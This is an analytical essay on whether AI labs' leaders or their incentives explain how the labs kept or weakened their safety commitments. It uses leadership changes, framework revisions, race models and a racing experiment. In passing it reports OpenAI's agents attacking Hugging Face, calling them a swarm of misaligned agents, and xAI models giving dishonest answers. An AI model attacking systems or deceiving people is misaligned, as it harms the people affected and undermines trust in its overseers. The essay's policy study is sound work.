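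Under Hassabis, Google published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, but released Gemini 3 Pro that November with its report. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* reports that Google had released four new Gemini models, Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, by the end of November 2026. Researchers could check how promptly Google published a safety report on each and compare that with its rivals' reporting over the same period. But Google's timing had already varied under Hassabis, so one late report under Kavukcuoglu would not show that he is less careful.

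It is also unclear how much authority Hassabis gave up. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* reports that he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, where Sundar Pichai remains chief executive. Kavukcuoglu says he still works very closely with Hassabis, but that Hassabis's priorities have moved away from the most advanced language models. Hassabis may therefore still have a large say in safety policy, even though someone else now runs the lab.

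The previous leadership also helped shape the new models. In an interview reported by موريس in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, Kavukcuoglu attributed their success to investments chosen six or seven months earlier, when Hassabis was still chief executive. Kavukcuoglu, then chief technology officer, may have made some of those choices himself. The first releases after the handover therefore reflect both men's decisions, and we should expect a leader's full effect to appear only once the lab releases models planned under him.

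Other things changed at Google at the same time. The reshuffle led several senior researchers to leave, including Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* describes the growing involvement of Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to about $205 billion, and its value fell by half a trillion dollars in a day because investors disliked the plan. The new models also put Google back at the top of industry rankings, which makes delays easier, although anxious investors make them harder.

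### Meta and Inflection

Meta changed the head of its AI work but not its chief executive. Mark Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang in June 2025 after Meta's models had disappointed, and Zuckerberg was still in charge in October 2026, when Exame's *Novo CEO da Meta?* (2026) discussed Wang as a possible successor. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Wang's company, Scale AI, as part of the hire. It then set up a new laboratory, and it planned capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion for 2026, according to Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026). Infobae's *Quién es Alexandr Wang, el joven prodigio de IA en Meta* (2026) reports that the finance chief warned in late 2025 of "very, very serious" financial consequences if the project failed.

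Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025 and made only one major release under it before Wang arrived, Llama 4 in April. It has since released several models in its Muse series. We could compare how Meta documented Llama 4 and the Muse models, though it has also revised its framework, so the promises are not identical. Any difference would reflect Wang, the money and the pressure to catch up, but not a change of chief executive, because Meta kept the same one.

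Inflection's leader and business changed at the same time. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the staff, and a new chief executive shifted the company from its consumer chatbot to selling AI to businesses. Inflection had made the White House commitments under Suleyman, but these covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, and Inflection described its best model at the time as approaching GPT-4, so it is not clear that any checkable promise came due before he left.

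In May 2024, after Suleyman had left, Inflection joined the Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. By METR's count in December 2025, neither Inflection nor Mistral had published one. Mistral had kept the same chief executive, so a company can miss the deadline without changing leaders. Inflection had also stopped building the most powerful models, which gave it less reason to write rules for them. Wang and colleagues' score for Inflection can't be used to compare the two periods, because it combines evidence from before and after Suleyman left.

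### OpenAI's executives in 2026

OpenAI lost many senior people in 2026 without changing its leader. In April, Brad Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to special projects, and Fidji Simo, who ran product and business work, went on medical leave, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands COO Brad Lightcap’s role as AGI chief steps away*. In July, Simo became a part-time adviser and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left. Lightcap and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left within days of each other in August. By the autumn, David Robinson, another safety lead, had resigned, and the head of computing infrastructure had set a date in November to leave, according to India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15*.

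Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer in August that the company had gone through different eras with different sets of leaders. But Mint also quotes him as saying, "I'm a constant, Sam [Altman] is a constant". If OpenAI keeps its promises equally well after these departures, either Altman or the market may be keeping its conduct steady. If it keeps fewer of them, the people who left may have mattered, but Altman may still matter too, because he has the final say over who replaces them.

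*OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave Heidecke's responsibilities to an executive in charge of both research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the change as the latest in a long line of safety departures and disbanded teams. If the combined post weakens safety work, whoever approved the reorganisation will be partly responsible. The reorganisation would then be what statisticians call a mediator, a factor through which the leader's influence passes. Someone who holds constant who runs safety, in order to isolate Altman's effect, will remove part of that effect.

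Simo's departure is the closest OpenAI has come to a natural experiment. She stepped down because a chronic illness had worsened during her leave (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*), so nobody chose the timing to suit the business. Comparing OpenAI before and after she left could in principle show how much its second most senior executive affected its products. It would reveal little about safety commitments, because Altman had the final say on those. News of Heidecke's exit also broke a day after news of hers, so her departure was not the only change at the time.

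OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days of both announcements. A simple before-and-after count of incidents would assign the attack to the new arrangement, although OpenAI had presumably built most of the test environment and chosen its safeguards under the old one.

xAI has lost even more of the people around its leader. All eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders left, the last of them shortly after xAI's merger with SpaceX, and Musk appointed Michael Nicolls as president, according to Arab48's *اضطرابات داخل "إكس إيه آي" مع رحيل مؤسسين وتحديات إدارية* (2026). Musk was still in charge in October, when he renamed the business SpaceXSI, according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026). If xAI's conduct has barely changed since the co-founders left, they probably had little influence over it, but Musk and his incentives would both remain possible explanations.

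### Which way the errors run

A biased comparison can still be useful if we know the direction of the bias. The table counts only commitments whose results outsiders could check. It includes NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI but also publishes models and a safety framework.

| Change | Due before | Due after | What a comparison could measure | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind, April 2023 | None | Several | Nothing | No comparison possible |
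| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | One or two | None in the next four months | A weaker board under the same chief executive | Makes the later period look worse |
| Inflection's chief executive, March 2024 | None | One, missed | Nothing | No comparison possible |
| OpenAI's safety leads, May 2024 | One | One in the next six months | The influence of senior safety staff | Exaggerates the harm from their leaving |
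| Meta's head of AI, June 2025 | One | Several | New management, money and strategy together | Could run either way |
| Google DeepMind's chief executive, August 2026 | At least two | Four by the end of November | A partial change of leader | Hides part of the effect |
| NVIDIA's chief executive, November 2026 | Not yet counted | Too early | A change of leader for mostly unrelated reasons | Probably the smallest |

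When we compare OpenAI before and after its board changed in November 2023, the known sources of error mostly make the later period look worse. Google released its first Gemini model that December, which increased the pressure on OpenAI. The Superalignment team had lost its strongest advocate, and former employees later became freer to talk. If OpenAI's conduct had improved despite all this, that would have been strong evidence that the old board had not been protecting the company's promises. Kahn's sources describe a deterioration, but we might have heard about one even if the old board had made no difference.

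Google DeepMind is the only case of a lasting change of chief executive with safety commitments in force before and after. The comparison will probably understate how much the two leaders differ, because Hassabis kept some influence and the new chief executive's first models were already in development. If the lab's record stays the same through early 2027, that will be weak evidence that Hassabis made no difference. A sharp change not seen at rival labs would be more informative, although Google's new competitive position might also explain it.

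NVIDIA may eventually provide a cleaner test. On 12 November 2026, it announced that Jensen Huang had resigned and that Colette Kress, its finance chief, would be interim chief executive. The board had met to discuss removing him after press reports about his private life, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation*. His exit therefore probably had little to do with NVIDIA's models or safety policy, which makes it closer to an exogenous departure than the change at Google DeepMind. But NVIDIA earns most of its money from chips, so even a clear result might not apply to a company that depends on releasing models.

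## Comparing a leader before and after a change of incentives

A developer's situation can change while its leader stays, so we can also hold the leader fixed and see whether the firm's conduct follows its incentives. Write s₀ for the old situation and s₁ for the new one. The effect of the change on a firm led by A is

Y(A, s₁) − Y(A, s₀).

Changes of incentives under the same leader are much easier to find than changes of chief executive. Since early 2025 the leading developers have changed their corporate form, taken money from new sources and come under new laws, nearly always under the same chief executive. If xAI kept its safety commitments less well after its merger with SpaceX, a change of leader could not explain the decline, because Musk ran xAI before and after.

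The comparison can rule out anything that stayed the same as the cause of a change in conduct, including the leader's character and the firm's founders, habits and products. If conduct barely changes when incentives do, any of these may have kept it steady. A leader can also change his mind while in the job. Amodei knew more about testing models in 2026 than in 2023, so a change in Anthropic's conduct between those years was not necessarily caused by its incentives.

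### Changes of incentives since 2025

| Change | Date | What was new | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2025 | Signatories must keep a safety framework and account for changes to it | European Commission, and the firms that signed |
| OpenAI's restructuring | October 2025 | A benefit corporation in which the nonprofit foundation holds 26% | Altman and the board, with California's agreement |
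| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Breaking one's own framework can be illegal | State legislature |
| xAI's merger into SpaceX | February 2026 | SpaceX's money, and later its public shareholders | Musk |
| Anthropic's filing and stock listing | Autumn 2026 | Public shareholders | Anthropic's founders and board |
| OpenAI's preparations for a listing | From 2026 | A need to impress future shareholders | Altman and the board |

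Leaders helped cause most of these changes. If the merger made xAI less careful, Musk would still be part of the cause, because he chose to merge. The laws are less affected by this problem, since no chief executive decided when they would take effect. But they applied to all the leading developers at about the same time, which leaves no similar firm outside them for comparison.

The date when incentives change is also less clear than it seems, because a firm that expects to list its shares next year already has a reason to please investors. In February 2026, more than half a year before its listing, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anyone who dates the new incentives from the listing will count that decision as one made under the old incentives.

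It is also not obvious how each change should affect a developer's behavior. SpaceX's money makes it easier for xAI to delay a model, but SpaceX's shareholders may not want a delay. SB 53 discourages firms from breaking their promises, which also gives them a reason to weaken any promise they might break.

### Which promises firms weakened

The most detailed dated evidence concerns the text of the commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and compared twelve pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a firm binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may", and recorded whether the firm had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed each older commitment, or moved it to another document. The study covers 710 commitments, 173 of which appeared only in the newer version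 of a pair.

Zhu counted a change if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what the firm would publish, or what would follow from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted, but renumbering a section didn't. When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

For each revision we can calculate

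share weakened = weakened / (weakened + strengthened),

where "weakened" includes commitments that the firm removed or moved elsewhere. The table applies this to the six firms, leaving out a minor edit that xAI made to its draft in February 2025. The last column divides the weakened commitments by all the commitments in the older version, including those that did not change.

| Revision | Published | Weakened | Strengthened | Share weakened | Weakened, as a share of all old commitments |
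|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 82% | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 93% | 81% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 94% | 73% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 71% | 52% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 38% | 15% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 46% | 22% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 69% | 23% |
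| xAI, draft to first final version | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 63% | 40% |
| xAI, August to December version | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 25% | 2% |
| xAI, December to June version | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 71% | 50% |

Across all twelve pairs, which include one from the Korean company Naver, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them.

If a leader's settled attitude decided how a firm revises its commitments, two revisions under the same leader should be more alike than two under different leaders. They were only slightly more alike. Leaving out xAI's December revision, which changed only four old commitments, the share of commitments weakened differed by an average of 17 percentage points between revisions under the same leader (11 for Amodei, 33 for Hassabis and 8 for Musk) and 23 points between revisions under different leaders.

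That result depends heavily on Google DeepMind, because there are only three leaders to compare. Under the same leader, Google DeepMind mostly weakened its promises in September 2025 and mostly strengthened them seven months later. The gap between those two revisions is about 70% as wide as the gap between OpenAI and Meta, the two firms furthest apart. If Google DeepMind were excluded, revisions would differ by an average of 9 points under the same leader and 22 under different ones, and leaders would seem to matter a great deal.

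If each change was independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 15 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for DeepMind's shift. But a firm that rewrites one section may change several commitments for a single reason, so the true standard error is larger.

The figures can't yet show the effects of two of the biggest changes in incentives, because OpenAI's only revision in the study came six months before its restructuring, and Anthropic's came before its listing. OpenAI is writing a new version, which will allow a first comparison, with Altman in charge both before and after the restructuring.

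### What the figures leave out

Zhu gives every commitment the same weight. Anthropic's promise to pause training if a model became too capable for its security measures counts as one weakened commitment. So does Microsoft's promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, which it changed to every twelve. A firm that made ten trivial cuts would therefore look worse than one that gave up only its most important promise.

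Firms that made more promises have more to weaken. Anthropic and OpenAI still rank highest in the last column of the table, which partly corrects for this but not for how strict the old promises were. A firm that promised to stop can only maintain or weaken that promise, while one that promised to "consider" stopping can easily strengthen it. Anthropic's high share may partly reflect how much it promised in 2023.

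How we count new commitments also makes a large difference. Meta added 57 in April 2026, far more than any other firm. If we counted every addition as a strengthening, the share weakened would fall from 46% to 14% for Meta and from 93% to 65% for Anthropic's version 3.0. That would be too generous, since a new commitment may be worded only as something the firm "may" do.

A system built on Anthropic's Claude produced the first version of the coding, which Zhu then corrected. No other person coded the texts independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 entries, the share weakened was 77% and 78%, compared with 85% in Zhu's coding. Changing the coder therefore shifts the result by about as much as the difference between Musk's two main revisions. If Claude's coding was biased in Anthropic's favor, Anthropic's true share would be even higher.

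Finally, these are changes to texts, and a firm can weaken a promise without changing its behaviour. For example, xAI broke its limit on dishonesty in August 2025 but left it in the December version. The June 2026 version replaced the limit with a general judgement about whether risks are acceptable. xAI can no longer breach the old limit, so its breach record may improve even if its models give dishonest answers as often as before.

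### How firms responded to the same law

SB 53 took effect between two revisions at three of the firms, all of which kept their leaders. The share of changes that weakened commitments rose from 82% to 93% at Anthropic and fell from 71% to 38% at Google DeepMind. At xAI it rose from 59% to 71%. The 59% pools the three earlier revisions, including the minor edit to the draft, in which 19 of 32 changes weakened commitments.

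We can also use difference in differences here by subtracting one firm's response to the law from another's. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, this gives 11 − (−33), or 44 points. Both firms faced the same law, so the law alone can't explain a difference that large. Either the leaders reacted to it differently or something else in the two firms' situations changed. xAI's increase is even harder to interpret, because the merger happened in the same months and the standard error, about 12 points, is as large as the increase. Across all twelve pairs, the share weakened fell slightly, from 78% before the law to 72% after it.

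SB 53 also requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version within thirty days, with a justification. Zhu measured how well firms explained their changes before and after the law by checking whether a reader of the firm's own announcement or changelog would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. The share of changes that failed this test rose from 60% to 67%. Weakened commitments failed more often than strengthened ones, at 70% against 52%.

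xAI published no account at all for any of its four revisions, according to Zhu, including the one in June 2026 that added or changed 44 commitments. The law doesn't define a material modification, so it is for a court to say whether xAI owed the public an explanation. Anthropic, by contrast, has published a marked-up comparison for most of its revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest one Zhu traced.

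xAI's silence lasted through the merger and the new law, which is what we would expect if it came from Musk. It is also what we would expect from a firm that never hired anyone to write changelogs. And the law's penalties may simply be too small to change anything.

### A retreat that several firms shared

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all retreated from their pledges to pause, and the versions in Zhu's collection show when the relevant rules changed:

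- In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones.
- In September 2025 Google DeepMind began to let its deployment decisions take account of how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.
- In February 2026 Anthropic limited its promise to delay development to periods when it believes it has a significant lead.
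- In April 2026 Meta replaced a rule against releasing high-risk models with permission to release them once safeguards have reduced the risk.

Four firms with four different leaders weakened their safety commitments within a year, and three of the new rules refer to what competitors do. Differences between the leaders can't explain a change that all four firms made. Zuckerberg, for example, says much less about catastrophe than the other three leaders, but Meta weakened its commitments too.

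A comparison between firms would miss a change that raises every firm's rate of broken promises by the same amount. Suppose Firm P breaks 10% of its promises and Firm Q breaks 30%, and then competition adds 20 points to both. P is still 20 points better than Q, so someone who looks only at the difference will see no effect of competition, even though P's rate has tripled. Following each firm over time would show the increase.

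However, a common movement among four leaders doesn't show that any leader would have done the same, because those four may share traits that a different kind of leader would lack. Nor does it show that the pressure came from outside the group. OpenAI changed its rule first, and its competitors may have followed because OpenAI's retreat made their own promises harder to keep. If OpenAI would have kept its rule under someone else, then Altman's decision set off what looks like a general trend.

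Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes a model in which this can happen. Several players compete by doing something unsafe, such as developing AI quickly, and all are in danger if the activity passes some unknown threshold. In equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing course alone, they all choose the same level of activity, even if some value winning far more than others. Which levels can be an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player.

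One leader could have an enormous effect in that race even though all the players behave identically. Replacing the most reckless player could change what everyone does, while replacing most other players with somebody equally or more careful would leave the possible outcomes unchanged. An observer who saw only the identical conduct might therefore conclude, wrongly, that no leader matters.

Meta rose and xAI fell in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 rankings while both kept the same leaders, so a change of leader cannot explain either move. Meta had published its new framework in April, and the institute praised its fuller account of risks and threats. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

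The changes in xAI's and Meta's rankings may not reflect changes in their conduct. Different reviewers could grade the same evidence differently, and a new company on the list can push others down. The two changes are also not independent, since xAI lost a place when Meta overtook it. In the July edition, only 0.23 points on a four-point scale separated xAI in seventh place from Z.ai in fifth, so a small change in a few grades could account for much of xAI's fall.

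### An experiment with many leaders

There are few real AI developers to study, but volunteers can take their role in an experiment. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who each ran an imaginary company racing against one other company. Each person's situation changed from round to round, so the experiment provides the comparison we want, between the same person's choices in different situations, for hundreds of people.

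In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, a player earned 2.4 points for choosing Unsafe and 1 for choosing Safe, and against an Unsafe rival, 2 points for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

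A winner could still lose all their points. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would have a 45% chance of losing their points.

Both of the main predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles before the race, also did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The findings that gave the paper its title came from analyses the researchers devised after seeing these results, so they need confirmation.

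In those analyses, the rival's last move best predicted whether a player chose Unsafe. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 2.3 times as high. Some of this may come from differences between pairs, because two bold players will both choose Unsafe often even if neither reacts to the other. The preregistered model included a separate baseline level of Unsafe play for each pair. In that model, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds by a factor of only about 1.3, compared with 1.9 in the most similar of the main models, and the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

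The evidence on race position is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so the player behind was more likely to take the risk. The relationship reversed after a player's own Unsafe choice. A simpler model that estimated one effect of position across all situations showed no clear effect.

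First-round choices are the most informative about leaders, because nobody had seen a rival move yet and the choice reflected the player more than the race. Players who began with Unsafe had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing it later that other players had. Controlling for position and both players' last moves reduced this ratio to about 1.2, which was only marginally significant. This suggests a modest personal tendency that persists when the situation changes. The true tendency may be stronger, because a single yes-or-no choice is a crude measure of character.

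Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations and that they did not isolate the effect of one move on the next. All the players also faced the same amount of competition, so the experiment can't show how they would have behaved with less of it. The players could harm only themselves, and someone who gambles with their own points may be more careful with other people's lives, or may find them easier to ignore.

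### When incentives leave a choice

We can use economists' models to predict how firms would behave if only incentives mattered. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms as competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

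A made-up example shows why a firm would do that. Suppose the winner gains 10, a catastrophe costs every firm 30, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. Now take a firm with a one-in-five chance of winning:

- If it races, it expects 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −10.8.
- If it quits and the others continue with the same risk, it expects −0.4 × 30 = −12.

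It does better by racing, unless its departure would reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 4 percentage points.

The model could explain why some leaders warn of catastrophe while hurrying towards it. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, such leaders may sincerely want everyone to slow down but gain nothing by slowing down alone. They may also call for regulation because it would bind their rivals too. If so, we can learn little from a leader's warnings or calls for regulation about how his firm will behave while the race continues.

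A leader could still make a difference through commitment. In the model, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution causes its rivals to slow down too. The safety frameworks were a poor test of this because every firm could change its own framework, so rivals had little reason to believe that a firm would keep a pledge to pause once pausing hurt its business.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that the same incentives can support opposite conduct. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate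 β.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is. The economists compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which firms that are level advance only as fast as safety research.

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| λ between the two limits | Both racing and pacing |
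| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get when they both race instead of both pacing. If the danger is smaller than that, each firm gains by racing even if the other would have held back. The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. That firm gives up its own growth by slowing down, without slowing its rival, so the danger must be greater before slowing down is worthwhile.

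In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9, the firms could either both pace or both race. A firm that starts level with its rival and with safety research can expect a total profit of 0.40 times its current rate of profit if both pace and about 0.34 times if both race, so both would be better off pacing. But if each expects the other to race, each will race, and neither can reach the better outcome by slowing down on its own.

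In the middle range, therefore, incentives alone are not enough to predict what the firms do, because that also depends on what each expects of the other, which leaders can influence. Two leaders who trust each other may pace where two others would race, even if all four care only about profit. In the earlier notation, Y(A, s) and Y(B, s) can differ for the same s if s includes a rival who responds to who is in charge.

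The middle range has a width of (1 − g)β, the difference between the two limits, and is wider when a rival's progress does a firm more damage. In this model, fierce competition therefore increases the range of situations in which expectations decide the outcome, although people usually cite it to argue that leaders don't matter.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can develop a model before its rival finds out, it can build a lead before the rival responds. Pacing is then impossible at low hazards, and possible at intermediate ones only if the rival finds out soon enough. A law requiring firms to disclose what their unreleased models can do would therefore change their incentives even if it didn't limit their speed.

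The model has two firms instead of six, and nobody knows the real hazard. The model also assumes that both firms agree on the hazard, but the leaders of AI developers disagree about it. Suppose Amodei believed that λ was above the upper limit and Zuckerberg believed it was below the lower one. Amodei would see a reason to slow down even if his rival raced, and Zuckerberg would see a reason to race even if his rival slowed down. They would then behave differently under identical incentives, even if they cared equally about things other than profit.

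## The order of leaders' statements and policy revisions

A leader's belief about the danger of AI can have caused a policy only if the leader held it before the firm decided on the policy. We can't observe beliefs, but the leaders of AI developers often talk about risk and their firms date their policies, so we can check whether a statement came before a revision. If the leader's view drives policy, the statement should come before the revision and should let a reader predict whether the firm will strengthen or weaken its commitments. If the leader is justifying a decision the firm made for other reasons, the statement should come with the revision or after it.

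### How the order can mislead

Outsiders usually know when a leader spoke and when the firm published its new policy, but not when the firm decided on it. A statement made after publication must have come after the decision, but one made before publication may have come before or after it. An early statement therefore doesn't prove that the leader spoke before the firm decided.

Anthropic provided two examples in autumn 2026. On 30 November, Amodei wrote in an essay that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next system. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported this as news, but Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, according to *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026).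 The decision was therefore at least five weeks older than the essay. In September, Amodei had committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check whether it follows its safety practices. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, dates METR's work inside Anthropic from 12 August, a month before that commitment.

Dates on documents can be wrong too. Zhu found nine cases in which developers had changed the text of a framework file without giving it a new version number.

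A leader who knows that an unpopular revision is coming may also argue for it in the weeks before, so that the revision seems to follow from their views. When the statement comes after the revision, the leader may still have held the view for years and explained it only once the revision gave them a reason to.

Finally, one outside event can prompt both the statement and the revision. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework and Amodei called for slower development. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay, points out that other hacks and an Anthropic researcher's widely publicised resignation had also made safety a mainstream concern by then. A leader's speech about runaway agents that August would have appeared to predict any policy change his firm made in the autumn.

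When a firm revises its policy often, a leader's statement may precede a revision by coincidence. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If Amodei had published an essay on a random day in that period, it would have preceded the next version by 17 days on average, regardless of its content.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

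| Date | What Anthropic or Amodei did |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes version 1.0 of its policy |
| 15 October 2024 | In version 2.0, it says it might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones |
| 26 January 2026 | Amodei publishes "The Adolescence of Technology" |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes version 3.0 |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
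| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic discloses a training delay in its prospectus |
| 19 November 2026 | Its shares start trading |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" |

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original promise to pause applied to both deployment and development. The company dropped the promise in version 3.0, four weeks after Amodei published one of his gravest warnings, a 38-page essay, in January. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the essay as a warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage without quick intervention.

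Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable future models, such as protecting model weights from the best-equipped states, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible".

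The second and third reasons are pressures that any leader of Anthropic would have faced. The first is a limit of the science that would exist even without competitors. That limit doesn't explain why the company weakened its promise, because ambiguity is also a reason for more caution. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases.

All three reasons appeared with the revision, as we would expect whether or not they had caused it. The clause of October 2024 is more informative. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. "Always" is a slight overstatement, since version 1.0 mentioned loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency. But the 2024 clause shows that Anthropic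 was considering relaxing its commitments because of competitors 16 months before it dropped the pause, so it didn't invent that justification in February 2026.

The incentive explanation predicted the dropped promise better than the leadership explanation did. Someone who read Amodei's warnings in January would not have expected a weaker policy in February. Hermle and Leicht, who ignored leaders' warnings and looked at investors and competitors, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard inconvenient policies.

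Amodei's views were a better guide to what replaced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a January essay in which he wrote that transparency legislation was the right place to start. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and set public, nonbinding goals that it would grade its progress toward. It said it had borrowed this approach from its proposals for legislation. Amodei's view may have shaped the policy, or he may have been preparing readers for it. Anthropic had probably started drafting version 3.0 before he published the essay, so we can't tell which from the essay coming out four weeks earlier.

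Amodei may also be the wrong person to study. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, advocated the changes. If Karnofsky persuaded Amodei, the change began with an adviser, and Amodei contributed by being open to persuasion.

### The two pacing essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had convinced him over the preceding few months that the industry must slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He also wrote that pausing had made "little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. This does not contradict Anthropic's promise that year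 to pause, which applied only if a future model became too dangerous for its safeguards.

The training delay is the best evidence in this sequence that Amodei's views mattered. He called for slower development on 12 September. By 26 October, Anthropic had postponed a training run for more than a month, just before a stock listing, when we would expect its incentives to favour speed. It warned investors in the prospectus that such delays could reduce its revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

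There are several reasons to discount this. Anthropic wrote in October that it had "recently" chosen the delay, so it may have decided before or after the September essay. It told investors that the delay was meant to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft, which a company unconcerned about catastrophe would also want to do. Amodei added only in November that Anthropic wanted better alignment, meaning closer agreement between the model's behaviour and what its developers intend. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

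The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it appears. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares, and the leading company loses least if everyone slows down. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, so outsiders can't check whether it changed. The shares rose by about 7% on the day of the second essay, although index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

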